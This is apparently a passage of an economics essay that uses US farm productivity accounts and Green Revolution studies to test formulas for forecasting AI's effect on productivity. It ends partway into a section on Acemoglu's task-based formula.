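Suppose crops bring in 55 percent of revenue and grow by 4 percent in a year, while livestock brings in 45 percent and grows by 1 percent. Total output grows by 2.65 percent. Labour, at 20 percent of cost, falls by 5 percent, and land, at 25 percent, falls by 1 percent. Machinery, at 5 percent, rises by 3 percent, and materials, at 50 percent, rise by 2 percent. Total inputs fall by 0.1 percent, so TFP grows by 2.75 percent.

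Because each input is weighted by its share of total cost, even a mass departure of workers has a modest effect on total inputs. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Behind the Data*, farm labour fell by 2.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1999. Labour was about a quarter of total cost, so its decline reduced the growth of total inputs by only 0.6 percentage points a year.

The economists also adjust inputs for quality. They sort farm workers into 192 groups by sex, age, education and whether they are hired or self-employed, and count an hour from a better-paid group as more labour. For pesticides, they estimate how much of the price reflects properties such as potency. Wang, Nehring and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Measurement of Output, Inputs, and Total Factor Productivity in U.S. Agricultural Productivity* that farmers used 15 times as much pesticide in 2019 as in 1948 with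 this adjustment, and 8 times as much without it. Using the unadjusted figure would make TFP growth look faster, because the effect of stronger chemicals, which farmers paid for, would be counted as a gain in efficiency. The accounts do not include rainfall as an input, so a drought lowers measured TFP and a good summer raises it.

### Growth from 1948 to 2023

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, last updated in June 2026, reports that from 1948 to 2023 output grew 1.52 percent a year, inputs grew 0.12 percent and total factor productivity grew 1.40 percent. In 2023 farmers produced about 3.1 times as much as in 1948 with about 9 percent more inputs.

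The mix of inputs changed much more than the total. The yearly rates imply that labour fell by 73 percent and land by 29 percent, while materials such as fertilizer, pesticides, fuel, feed and seed rose by 146 percent. The text beside the table gives 76, 28 and 109 percent, but Wang, Nehring and colleagues reported those figures for 1948 to 2021.

USDA also divides the record into twelve periods, each running from one business-cycle peak to the next. The last column below gives TFP growth rates from the January 2024 release of the same accounts.

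| Period | Output, % a year | Inputs, % a year | TFP, % a year | TFP in the 2024 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–53 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 1953–57 | 0.75 | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 1957–60 | 4.08 | 0.39 | 3.67 | 3.41 |
| 1960–69 | 1.73 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 1969–73 | 2.42 | 0.22 | 2.20 | 2.04 |
| 1973–79 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 1979–81 | 2.63 | −1.66 | 4.36 | 3.82 |
| 1981–90 | 0.74 | −1.45 | 2.23 | 2.08 |
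| 1990–2000 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 1.47 | 1.49 |
| 2000–07 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 2007–19 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 2019–23 | 3.33 | 0.14 | 3.19 | 5.57 (2019–21) |

Growth rates from short periods can be badly misleading. Total factor productivity (TFP) rose about 2.8-fold over the full 75 years. It would have risen about 25-fold at the 1979–81 rate, but only 1.5 percent in total at the 1948–53 rate.

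Some of the variation comes from weather and some from farmers' spending. In the 1970s exports boomed and credit was cheap, so farmers bought a lot of machinery and materials, and TFP grew slowly even though output grew fast. When interest rates jumped in the early 1980s, farmers cut back on equipment. Output growth fell to 0.74 percent a year while TFP growth rose to 2.23 percent, so which decade looks better depends on the measure.

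Recent periods are the least reliable, because USDA revises them most and because the input data can show implausible changes. In the 2024 release, TFP grew by 5.58 percent a year between 2019 and 2021, with 2.23 points coming from higher output and 3.35 from lower inputs. About half of the fall in inputs was a drop in the measured quality of farm labour, which had risen over the previous twelve years. Hours worked rose slightly. A change in the survey data seems a likelier cause than such an abrupt reversal in the skills of the farm workforce.

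An earlier surge faded in much the same way. Wang, Ball and colleagues (2016) reported in *Productivity Growth Is Still the Major Driver in Growing U.S. Agricultural Output* that TFP growth had rebounded to 1.45 percent a year in 2007–13. The current estimate for 2007–19 is 0.51 percent a year. For both to be right, TFP would have had to fall by about 0.4 percent a year from 2013 to 2019. The USDA Economic Research Service plans an update at the end of 2027 that will extend the series to 2025, which should show whether the latest surge is real.

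### Why output per hour grew three times as fast

Deming reports in *What steam power and generative AI have in common* that American farm output per hour of work rose fourfold between 1930 and 1960, or about 4.7 percent a year. Over the same period, farming's share of employment fell from 20 percent to 6 percent. The number of farms fell from more than 6.5 million to just over 3 million on roughly the same acreage, so the average farm doubled in size.

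The USDA series covers only the last twelve of those years. Between 1948 and 1960, output per unit of labour rose by about 90 percent and TFP by about 15 percent. Most of the TFP gain came after 1957.

Farming's lead over manufacturing in productivity growth persisted long after 1960. Wang, Heisey and colleagues (2015), in *Agricultural Productivity Growth in the United States*, found that farm output per hour grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1948 and 2011, compared with 2.4 percent in manufacturing. The lead was much smaller in total factor productivity (TFP), which grew by 1.42 percent a year in farming and 1.12 percent in manufacturing.

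Output per hour rises whenever farmers use more of anything else with each hour of work. Each of these other inputs contributes its growth relative to labour, multiplied by its share of cost. Materials and services, for example, grew by 1.27 percent a year while quality-adjusted labour fell by 2.41 percent, so materials per unit of labour grew by about 3.7 percent. Their average share of cost was 48 percent, so they contributed about 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation for the other inputs, using the average of the 1948 and 2011 cost shares, accounts for the whole 4.3 percent.

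| Source of growth in output per hour, 1948–2011 | Points a year |
|---|---|
| More materials and services per worker | 1.8 |
| TFP | 1.4 |
| More land per worker | 0.5 |
| Better-qualified workers | 0.4 |
| More machinery, buildings and inventories per worker | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.3 |

The figure for machinery looks small given how widely farms used tractors. Machinery, buildings and inventories together made up only 4 to 8 percent of farm costs, partly because the price of machinery fell by about two-thirds relative to wages. Tractor fuel, repairs and hired machine work count as materials and services instead. So do the fruit-picking crews that farmers hire through labour brokers. Those workers' hours do not count as farm labour, so output per farm hour overstates how much labour farming has saved.

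Deming compares the fourfold rise in farming with the 20 to 25 percent gains in trials of AI, but the farm figure includes the effects of thirty years of new machines, chemicals and larger farms, while the trials gave people one new tool. A forecast of total factor productivity, such as Acemoglu's, should be compared with total factor productivity in farming.

### Where the 3.3 percent comes from

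Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measure how much automation has contributed to the growth of several American industries. Using USDA data, they find that farm TFP grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021, more than twice USDA's own figure.

Most of the difference comes from what they count as output. USDA uses gross output, meaning everything that leaves the farm, and treats materials as an input alongside labour, land and machinery. Jones and Tonetti use value added, which leaves materials out of both output and inputs. Their cost shares are 0.57 for capital and 0.43 for labour, which add up to one, so materials have no share. Capital must include land, because machinery, buildings and inventories alone cost farmers less than labour.

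The conversion follows from the definition of value added. Let *s* be the share of materials in total cost and *v* = 1 − *s* the share of value added. If output grows at rate *y* and materials at rate *m*, then

growth of value added = (*y* − *sm*) / *v*

Labour and capital now make up the whole of cost, so their shares also grow by a factor of 1/*v*. Subtracting their weighted growth gives

value-added TFP growth = gross-output TFP growth / *v*

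For example, a farm that sells $100 of produce and spends $48 on materials has $52 of value added. If TFP rises by 1.4 percent, the farm produces $1.40 more from the same inputs. The materials bill doesn't change, so value added also rises by $1.40. The same $1.40 is a 1.4 percent gain in output and a 2.7 percent gain in value added.

Wang, Heisey and colleagues estimate that materials and services made up 40 percent of cost in 1948 and 56 percent in 2011, so the value-added share fell from 60 to 44 percent. The starting year also affects the growth rate. They calculate TFP growth of 1.42 percent a year for 1948–2011 but 1.6 percent for 1950–2010. Jones and Tonetti start in 1950. The table converts both USDA's current figure and the 1.6 percent figure.

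| Value-added share | From 1.40% (1948–2023) | From 1.6% (1950–2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (1948) | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| 52% (average of the two years) | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 44% (2011) | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Using the average share raises the figure from 1.6 percent to 3.1 percent, close to Jones and Tonetti's 3.3 percent. A later end date, a different data release and slightly different cost shares could plausibly explain the remaining difference.

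USDA has reason to use gross output. Farmers choose how much fertilizer to buy just as they choose how many people to hire, and in 1978 a panel of agricultural economists advised the department to use this method. Value added is easier to relate to the whole economy because, as Australia's Productivity Commission points out, it can be summed across industries without tracing what they sell to one another. GDP is such a sum, so a forecast of economy-wide TFP should be compared with the value-added figure. By that measure, farm TFP grew more than twice as fast as TFP in American private business as a whole, which grew 1.2 percent a year according to Jones and Tonetti.

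### Whether any one technology shows up

If a technology suddenly transformed farming, TFP growth should have changed when farmers adopted it. The best candidate in the post-war data is the last wave of mechanization. Between 1948 and 1953, farmers' use of machinery and equipment grew by 11.5 percent a year, or nearly 80 percent in all, while TFP grew by 0.02 percent a year.

Tractors could be useful without raising TFP. A tractor counts as an input in the accounts, so buying one raises TFP only if it adds more to output, or saves more in other costs, than it costs to own. Much of the benefit of mechanization therefore shows up in the industries that hired the former farm workers.

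The spread of chemical weedkillers is not obvious in the record of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Farmers used them on 10 percent of maize land in 1952 and on 90 percent in 1976, while TFP growth rose and fell. Genetically modified maize and soybeans went on sale in the mid-1990s, and TFP grew more slowly in 2000–07 than in the 1990s. Hybrid maize came too early for a proper test, because Iowa farmers had switched to it by 1940 and the TFP series starts in 1948.

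Because regions adopted each technology years apart, and one was often still spreading when the next arrived, a national average blends their effects together.

Wang, Heisey and colleagues ran statistical tests for breaks in the yearly data from 1948 to 2011. They found one break, an upward shift after 1985, and no sign of a slowdown. No new machine or seed obviously explains the shift. Its date fits better with the aftermath of the early-1980s rise in interest rates, when farmers were producing slightly more with much less equipment.

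Whether growth has slowed since then is still disputed. GAP Initiative (2026), a Virginia Tech programme that tracks farm productivity, reports that American TFP growth fell from a peak of 2.1 percent a year in the 1980s to 0.28 percent in 2011–20. USDA's separate dataset for comparing countries gives −0.05 percent for the same decade. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *International Agricultural Productivity*, that dataset is based mostly on United Nations figures and uses simplifying assumptions, so its American figures differ from the domestic ones.

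Wang, Heisey and colleagues warn against comparing decades, because arbitrary start and end dates can make a slowdown appear or disappear. The 2026 accounts avoid part of that problem by using peak-to-peak periods, and they still show TFP growth falling from about 1.6 percent a year in 1948–2000 to 0.45 percent in 2000–2019. Including the surge of 2019–23 raises average growth since 2000 to 0.9 percent, so the size of the slowdown depends heavily on four years of data that USDA may yet revise.

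### Crop yields over a longer period

Yield records go back much further than TFP estimates. American maize yields barely changed between the 1860s, when national records begin, and the 1930s, when hybrids began to spread. Between 1950 and 2010 they roughly quadrupled, from about 38 bushels an acre to about 153.

Older gains were slower still. Robert Allen, Stephen Broadberry and other economic historians have estimated English yields from medieval manor accounts and, for later centuries, from lists of dead farmers' possessions. English wheat yields took centuries to double, and even a doubling in 200 years would mean growth of only 0.35 percent a year, less than a sixth of the 2.3 percent a year for American maize yields after 1950.

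Rising yields do not necessarily mean rising efficiency, as the figures from Wang, Heisey and colleagues show.

| Decade | Maize yield, % a year | Wheat yield, % a year | Fertilizer use, % a year | Farm TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 3.6 | 4.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| 1960–70 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| 1970–80 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 1980–90 | 2.6 | 1.7 | −1.8 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −4.3 | 1.8 |
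| 2000–10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

In the 1960s farmers more than doubled their use of both fertilizer and pesticides, so a large part of the gain in yields came from using more inputs. In the 1980s they used less fertilizer, yet maize yields rose almost as fast as in the 1960s, and total factor productivity (TFP) grew at its fastest rate of the six decades.

The annual percentage growth in maize yields fell by more than two-thirds between the 1950s and the 2000s, but the annual gain in bushels per acre was much steadier. Yields of four of the five main crops followed roughly a straight line. Maize gained an average of 1.9 bushels an acre each year, which is 5 percent of a 38-bushel yield and 1.3 percent of a 153-bushel one. A forecaster who extended the percentage growth of the 1950s would have expected more than 300 bushels an acre by 2010, twice the actual yield.

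### How much research higher yields need

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes more and more research to keep yields growing. They converted research spending into the number of researchers it could hire, and divided the percentage growth in yields by that number. For maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat, the number of researchers rose steeply over several decades while yield growth stayed level or fell, so growth per researcher fell.

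Jones and Tonetti build a similar estimate for the whole economy into their model of AI. They assume that once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

The straight-line pattern in yields weakens the argument but does not overturn it. If breeders add the same number of bushels every year, percentage growth falls even when research, measured in bushels, is as productive as ever. But the number of researchers rose steeply, so the gain in bushels per researcher also fell.

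A second difficulty is that higher yields are only one goal of farm research. Weedkillers save labour, and vegetable breeders select for quality as well as yield. A seed that spares a farmer several passes over the field may leave the harvest unchanged, and its benefit would appear instead in TFP or output per hour. The finding on yields would be more convincing if farm TFP growth had also slowed, but the evidence for such a slowdown depends on the disputed years since 2000.

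American public spending on farm research, adjusted for inflation, grew quickly until the early 1980s, but in 2012 it was nearly 6 percent below its 1982 level. Private spending on research into farm inputs grew by more than a third between 1982 and 2010. Wang, Heisey and colleagues projected the effect of keeping public spending flat in cash terms after 2010, so that inflation eroded it. TFP growth would hardly change for ten years, because new research takes a long time to reach farms, but by 2050 it would fall from 1.42 percent a year to 0.86 percent.

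## How much the Green Revolution raised yields and incomes

The American farm accounts combine the effects of many technologies, but the Green Revolution is easier to study. Plant breeders released high-yielding varieties (HYVs) of different crops decades apart, and countries grew different mixes of those crops. Economists can therefore compare countries that stood to gain early with those that stood to gain late.

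In the most detailed study of this kind, Gollin and colleagues estimate that HYVs raised food-crop yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They also estimate that without HYVs, income per person in 2010 would have been about half as high, a difference of roughly 1.6 percentage points of growth a year. They stress that the income estimate is very uncertain. An economist who studied the same question with a different method found no average gain in income.

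### Release dates as an experiment

Comparing countries that planted a lot of the new seed with countries that planted little would be misleading. Countries whose governments build roads, schools and canals will probably both adopt the seed faster and grow faster, and that growth might have come without the seed.

Gollin and colleagues therefore use the year in which an international research centre first released an HYV of a crop, rather than the year in which farmers in each country took one up. They argue that the release date had little to do with any single country's prospects. The international centres did most of the early breeding, and national programmes adapted their varieties. Donors funded the work because they feared famine and, during the Cold War, peasant revolution, and they focused mainly on countries that seemed at risk. Because the centres gave their seed away, a new variety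 became available in almost every country at about the same time.

The order in which crops improved depended largely on what scientists already knew. Researchers in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so breeders could start from good plants. Sorghum and millet, which were minor crops in rich countries, had received less research, and tropical root crops such as cassava had received even less.

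### From one crop to a whole country

The method has two stages. Gollin and colleagues begin with yields of individual crops in 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010, some 45,000 observations, and estimate

ln *Y*ₖᵢₜ = *β*ⱼ + *δ* ln *A*ₖᵢₜ + *μ*ₖᵢ + *μ*ᵢₜ + *ε*ₖᵢₜ

*Y* is the yield of crop *k* in country *i* in year *t*, *A* is the area harvested, and *ε* is what the equation doesn't explain. *j* is the number of years since the crop's first HYV was released, so *β*ⱼ measures how much higher the yield is *j* years after the release. *μ*ₖᵢ accounts for lasting differences, such as one country having better wheat land than another. *μ*ᵢₜ accounts for anything that affects all of a country's crops in a given year, such as a drought, a war or a general move to machinery.

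This leaves the yield of one crop relative to other crops in the same country and year. If a country's wheat yields rise by 60 percent after the new wheat arrives, while yields of a crop that breeders ignored rise by 10 percent, the estimated effect of HYVs is 1.6/1.1 = 1.45, a gain of about 45 percent. Gollin and colleagues compare against crops whose HYVs had not yet arrived, plus nine minor crops, including quinoa, taro and buckwheat, on which breeders had done little work.

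In the ten years before a release, *β* is close to zero, so yields of the crops that later improved were not already rising faster than those of other crops. Ten years after a release, yields are 9 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and after 40 years they are 75 percent higher. The gain builds slowly because farmers take time to switch varieties and breeders keep releasing better ones. Gollin and colleagues then fit a single rate of extra growth to each crop. The last column below shows that rate compounded from the release year to 2010.

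| Crop | First HYV | Extra yield growth, % a year | Implied gain by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 1965 | 1.4 | 87% |
| Rice | 1966 | 1.2 | 66% |
| Maize | 1966 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Barley | 1979 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Millet | 1982 | 0.2 | 7% |
| Sorghum | 1983 | 0.6 | 19% |
| Cassava | 1984 | 0.7 | 19% |

The millet figure is too small to distinguish from zero.

The second stage turns these crop gains into one number for each country. Gollin and colleagues weight each crop's gain by its share of the value of the country's food crops in 1961–64, before the new seeds arrived:

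*GR*ᵢₜ = Σ *S*ₖᵢ e^(*α*ₖ*n*ₖₜ)

*S* is the crop's share, *α* is its extra yearly growth from the table, and *n* is the number of years since its release. A hypothetical country whose food crops are 70 percent rice, 10 percent wheat and 20 percent cassava has a *GR* of 0.7 × 1.66 + 0.1 × 1.87 + 0.2 × 1.19, or 1.59, by 2010, a gain of 59 percent. A country with 60 percent cassava, 30 percent millet and 10 percent maize gains only 22 percent. Among the real countries, the gain ranges from 14 percent to nearly 80 percent and averages 44 percent, the headline figure, or 0.8 percent a year.

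That average assumes that farmers kept the same land and workers on the same crops. In practice they moved land towards the improved crops, and yields rose by more. In the same estimates, yields across all food crops would have been 49 percent lower in 2010 without HYVs, and would have grown by 0.5 percent a year since 1965 instead of 2.0 percent. The extra gain from moving land and labour is less certain than the gains in individual crops.

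### From yields to income

A 20 percent gain in yields matters more in a country where most people farm. To estimate the effect on income, Gollin and colleagues multiply ln *GR* by the share of workers in farming in 1961 and test whether GDP per person grew faster where the product is larger:

ln *y*ᵢₜ = *λ* (*F*ᵢ × ln *GR*ᵢₜ) + country effects + year effects + controls

Here *y* is GDP per person and *F* is the farm share of employment. The estimate of *λ* is 2.75. In the average country, *F* was about 0.7 and ln *GR* reached 0.37 by 2010. Multiplying the three gives about 0.70, and e^0.70 is about 2, so on this estimate HYVs roughly doubled income per person in a typical developing country.

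Gollin and colleagues then add up 83 countries under three alternative histories. In 2010:

| | Actual | HYVs ten years late | HYVs 25 years late | No HYVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-crop output per hectare | $812 | $687 | $541 | $416 |
| GDP per person | $7,580 | $6,306 | $4,885 | $3,693 |
| Change in GDP per person | – | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| Population, millions | 5,296 | 5,519 | 5,850 | 6,231 |
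| Total GDP, $ trillion | 40.1 | 34.8 | 28.6 | 23.0 |

They consider the last column implausible because it assumes that nothing would have replaced the missing varieties, whereas commercial breeders or national institutes would probably have produced something similar in time. They therefore prefer the scenario of a ten-year delay, which would have cost the developing world a total of $83 trillion in output between 1965 and 2010. Without any HYVs, the third of countries most exposed to them would have been 58 percent poorer, and the least exposed third 31 percent poorer.

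Although food became cheaper, population grew by 1.9 percent a year instead of the 2.3 percent expected without high-yielding varieties (HYVs), because births fell by more than infant and adult deaths. Fewer births meant that a larger share of people were of working age. Gollin and colleagues estimate that this larger share accounts for about a fifth of the gain in income per person.

### The gain as a growth rate

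These figures are levels of income in a single year, while most AI forecasts are growth rates. If income is *A* with a technology and *B* without it after *T* years, the technology added ln(*A*/*B*)/*T* to yearly growth.

| Measure | Working | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, 1965–2010 | ln(7,580/3,693)/45 | 1.6 |
| GDP per person of working age, 1965–2010 | 1.6 × 2.25/2.75 | 1.3 |
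| Total GDP, 1965–2010 | ln(40.1/23.0)/45 | 1.2 |
| GDP per person, 1965–85 | ln(4,885/3,693)/20 | 1.4 |
| GDP per person, 2000–10 | ln(7,580/6,306)/10 | 1.8 |

An exact halving of income over 45 years would give 1.5 points. The second row scales the result by 2.25, the estimate of *λ* for output per working-age person.

The last two rows come from the delay scenarios. Gollin and colleagues model a ten-year delay by giving each country in 2010 the benefit it actually had in 2000. The 17 percent loss is therefore what HYVs added between 2000 and 2010. The rounded 17 percent gives 1.9 points a year, and the dollar figures give 1.8. Likewise, the gap between a 25-year delay and no HYVs is what HYVs had added by 1985.

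The contribution seems to grow over time partly because the method gives each crop a constant rate of extra growth from its release to 2010, and later years include more crops. The method cannot show the gains tapering off once all farmers have switched, as they would for a single seed.

On the scale used earlier for AI forecasts, an economy of 100 that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year would reach 137 to 142 after ten years if annual growth were 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points higher. That is around the top of Aghion and Bunel's analogy-based estimates and below Moll and Imas's baseline. But the Green Revolution had this effect in economies where about 70 percent of people worked in agriculture, the sector it changed.

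### How firm the income estimate is

In tests by Gollin and colleagues, the yield estimates change little when the sample leaves out poor-quality data, the countries that host research centres or the nine comparison crops. The income estimate is much less precise. Its standard error of 0.87 gives a 95 percent range for *λ* of about 1.0 to 4.5, or 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points of growth a year in the average country.

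It also depends on choices about the sample and the controls. The last column below converts each estimate as before, using *λ* × 0.37 × 0.7 / 45.

| Version | *λ* (standard error) | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.75 (0.87) | 1.6 |
| Removing each country's growth trend from 1950–64 | 2.14 (1.13) | 1.2 |
| Adding countries that depend on oil or diamonds | 1.49 (1.04) | 0.8 |
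| Adding those countries and controlling for diamond output | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Gollin and colleagues have a good reason to leave out the mining and oil countries. Most of the drop in that row comes from Botswana and Equatorial Guinea, which grew extremely fast after finding diamonds and oil and had little to gain from HYVs. The trend adjustment is harder to dismiss because it accounts for the possibility that some countries were growing faster anyway.

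The estimate depends more on rice than on any other crop. If rice is treated as a crop without HYVs, the estimate falls to 1.0 and is no longer statistically significant. Gollin and colleagues reply that this version omits the most important part of the Green Revolution from the measure, which distorts the result for the other crops. They are probably right, but the dependence on rice means that much of the evidence comes from rice-growing countries, many of them in Asia, where several economies grew quickly for many reasons.

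Some of the measured gain may also reflect losses in other countries, because the method measures how far countries with suitable HYVs pulled ahead of the rest. If cheap Asian grain lowered farmers' incomes in countries without suitable HYVs, the gap would overstate the gain to countries that had them. If it instead helped food buyers everywhere, the gap would understate that gain. Gollin and colleagues say their totals leave out effects on world prices and trade, as well as environmental damage.

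### The 2018 version and its arithmetic

In a 2018 working paper with the same title, Gollin and colleagues measured adoption directly, using data on how much land farmers in 84 countries had planted with HYVs of ten crops between 1960 and 2000. Because growth might itself affect adoption, they predicted adoption from the climate, using UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates of the highest yield each crop could reach in each place. They found that putting 10 percent more of the land under HYVs raised GDP per person by about 15 percent, the same as in their 2016 draft. A simple regression on actual adoption gave 10 percent.

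HYVs covered 27 percent of the land in the average country by 2000, so the 2018 estimate implies a 50 percent rise in GDP per person, or 1.0 percentage point a year. They covered 58 percent in the developing world as a whole, which implies a 139 percent rise, or 2.2 points a year. The 2021 method gives about 1.6 points a year for both. Its figures depend on each country's original crops, so they don't count the extra HYVs that large Asian countries planted beyond what those crops would predict.

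The 2018 result for the average country is hard to believe at face value. GDP per person in that country rose by only 56 percent in 40 years, so schooling, industry and trade would have added almost nothing to growth, unless wars and crises cancelled out their effects. The 2021 estimates for the whole sample leave growth of 1.4 percent a year from other causes. Both versions compare countries by the crops they grew before the Green Revolution, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two independent studies would be.

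The working paper also explains why the effect is so large. HYVs yield about 50 percent more than older varieties, so a 10-percentage-point increase in adoption should raise yields by 5 percent. Farming was less than half of GDP in 1960, so GDP should rise by about 2.5 percent. Acemoglu's estimate for AI uses the same kind of multiplication, which here gives a sixth of the measured effect.

Output per farm worker rose by about 19 percent for every 10-percentage-point rise in adoption, much more than the 5 percent from the seed. Gollin and colleagues attribute about 3 of the 19 points to better seed across the ten crops, which covered 62 percent of the land, 2 to more land for each remaining worker, and 6 to extra investment in things like irrigation and tractors. They attribute the remaining 7 or 8 points to fertilizer, better health and schooling, and farmers giving up their worst land.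 This residual is the largest component, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Farming made up 44 percent of GDP in the average country, so a 19 percent rise in farm output per worker adds 8.4 percent to GDP. The other 6.7 percent comes from people leaving farming for work that produces more. That figure assumes a worker outside farming produces three times as much as a farm worker. But a farm labourer who moves to a city may produce less than the average city worker, and Gollin and colleagues acknowledge research in which the gap between farm and non-farm workers shrinks when economists compare similar people.

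*Fertilizing Growth* (2016) tracks how changes in the world price of fertilizer affected countries at different distances from the nearest nitrogen fertilizer plant. An extra half ton of staple crops per hectare led to a 13 to 20 percent rise in GDP per person. The farm share of employment was 3 to 4 percentage points lower after five years, and output per worker outside farming was about 20 percent higher after a decade. Because the paper relies on fertilizer prices instead of seeds, it is better corroboration than earlier drafts of the same study. Its finding on output outside farming differs from the 2018 accounting, in which higher productivity outside farming plays no part.

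### Evidence that better farming held back industry

Advances in farming can move workers out of agriculture or into it. In a country that grows its own food, better seed lets fewer people feed everyone, so the rest can take other jobs. In a country that trades freely, better seed makes farming more profitable, so the country may grow more crops for export and import its manufactured goods. The economist Kiminori Matsuyama showed in 1992 that such a country's economy could grow more slowly if factories become more efficient through experience, because the country would have fewer of them.

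Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, used FAO estimates of how much each place's potential yield would rise if farmers switched from traditional to modern methods once high-yielding varieties arrived. Across 271 Indian districts between 1961 and 1981, places with faster farm productivity growth had higher farm wages and better schools, health care and roads. They also had more unequal land ownership, more people working in farming, less manufacturing employment and less urban growth.

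Moscona found that farm productivity growth drew more land and labour into agriculture and did not raise national income on average across countries. His estimate of the income effect is slightly negative, and its margin of error makes sizeable gains unlikely. Income did rise in the quarter of countries that traded least in 1960, but it fell in the most open ones.

This contradicts Gollin and colleagues, who find that farm employment fell where HYVs had the most potential. Moscona suggests two faults in their 2018 method. They predicted adoption from climate but estimated its timing from actual adoption, which might respond to growth. Countries may also have grown different crops because they were already on different economic paths. Moscona's own simple regressions gave results close to theirs.

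The 2021 version addresses the first of these by using release dates instead of adoption data. It still uses each country's original crops, but it includes a test of the second. Countries whose crops later brought them the biggest gains from HYVs did not grow statistically significantly faster than others in the 1950s. In 2018, Gollin and colleagues had also tried a measure close to Moscona's, the rise in potential yield from traditional to modern farming, and still found the income gain. The FAO data alone therefore do not explain the disagreement.

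Moscona's measure covers modern farming as a whole, including machinery and fertilizer, while release dates relate more directly to the seeds. This favours the 2021 estimate as a measure of the effect of HYVs. His finding about trade may still hold, and if it does, an average for all developing countries would be a poor guide to any one of them.

### What local studies show

Several studies of smaller areas are consistent with Moscona's results for India. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig found that the Green Revolution raised the payoff to schooling in Indian villages, but that employment outside farming grew more slowly where farm productivity rose fastest. Richard Hornbeck and Pinar Keskin found little lasting benefit to industries outside farming in the American counties that could irrigate from the Ogallala aquifer, a huge water source beneath the Great Plains.

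Paula Bustos, Bruno Caprettini and Jacopo Ponticelli found that after Brazil legalised genetically engineered soybeans in 2003, industrial employment grew faster in places well suited to growing them. New maize had the opposite effect. The soybeans needed much less labour, so farm workers moved to factories, while the maize gave farmers more work to do. Moscona argues that HYVs were more like the maize, because they needed careful planting, weeding and watering, which kept people on the land.

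Gollin and colleagues reply that studies like these cannot measure the effect on a whole country. In poor countries, workers who leave farming often move to a distant city. A factory owner who can build anywhere may also choose a district where farm wages have not risen over one where they have. A local study would record this as damage to industry in the second district, even if the country had as many factories as before, or more.

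This reply explains why local and national results might differ. It does not answer Moscona's national estimates, which also show workers staying in farming.

### Was Indian output already rising?

Some historians of India, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone, doubt that the new seeds did as much as is usually claimed. They argue that Indian food output was already growing before 1965, and that severe droughts in 1965 and 1966 lowered the starting point and made the recovery look like a breakthrough. They credit much of the wheat boom to irrigation, subsidised fertilizer and guaranteed prices, and say that some of the added wheat replaced other crops, such as pulses.

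The 2021 method deals fairly well with the first two points. It credits HYVs only with growth beyond that of other crops in the same country and year, which excludes a general rise in Indian output or a general recovery from drought. The crop shares come from 1961–64, before the droughts. Mexico, whose farmers received improved wheat first, provides another check. Wheat yields began to climb there in the 1950s and in India in the late 1960s, after the seeds reached Indian farmers. Earlier growth in output is also compatible with a large effect from HYVs, since output can rise when farmers plant more land.

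The method cannot separate the effect of the seed from that of policies that favoured the same crop. If a government guaranteed the price of wheat and sent fertilizer to wheat farmers, wheat yields would rise relative to those of other crops, and the estimate would attribute the whole rise to the seed. But extra fertilizer would have achieved much less without the new, shorter plants, because the older varieties fell over under heavy doses. In the late 1950s, Indian rice farmers used about 2 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare, compared with more than 200 in Japan and Taiwan.

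If wheat took the best land and water from pulses, pulse yields would fall, and the gap between the two would overstate the gain from the new wheat. Gollin and colleagues' country-level results limit how large this bias could be. Average yields across all food crops rose by at least as much as the gains in individual crops predicted, which would not happen if farmers had only shifted good land and water between crops.

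The historians' argument does affect how to read the 44 percent gain in yield. That gain includes the effect of any extra fertilizer and water that farmers used because the new varieties responded to them, so total factor productivity must have risen by less than yield, as it did on American farms in the 1960s.

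## How to test a forecasting formula on past farm technologies

Acemoglu uses the same formula as Aghion and Bunel to forecast AI's effect on productivity, but their answers differ by a factor of ten. Economists have estimated how tractors and the Green Revolution's high-yielding seed affected national income, so both can be used to test the formula. For tractors, the formula comes fairly close to the estimated effect if the forecaster already knows how widely farmers will use them. For the Green Revolution, it gives about a fifth of the estimated gain.

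### How the formula works

The formula rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When part of an economy becomes more efficient, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by its percentage cost saving. Suppose a task costs $5 in an economy of $100, and a new tool cuts its cost by a tenth. The tool frees 50 cents' worth of labour and machinery, which can produce 50 cents' worth of something else, so the economy's output rises by 0.5 percent.

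*AI and productivity* (2025) includes an example by the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that multiplies only two terms. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and cognitive work makes up 60 percent of value added, the economy gains 18 percent.

The theorem is exact only for small changes. It also assumes an efficient economy, in which an hour of work is worth the same wherever people do it. If an hour is worth more in one sector than in another, a technology that moves workers between them can raise or lower output by more than the cost saving.

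Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to tasks. Aghion and Bunel write his version with four terms:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of cost

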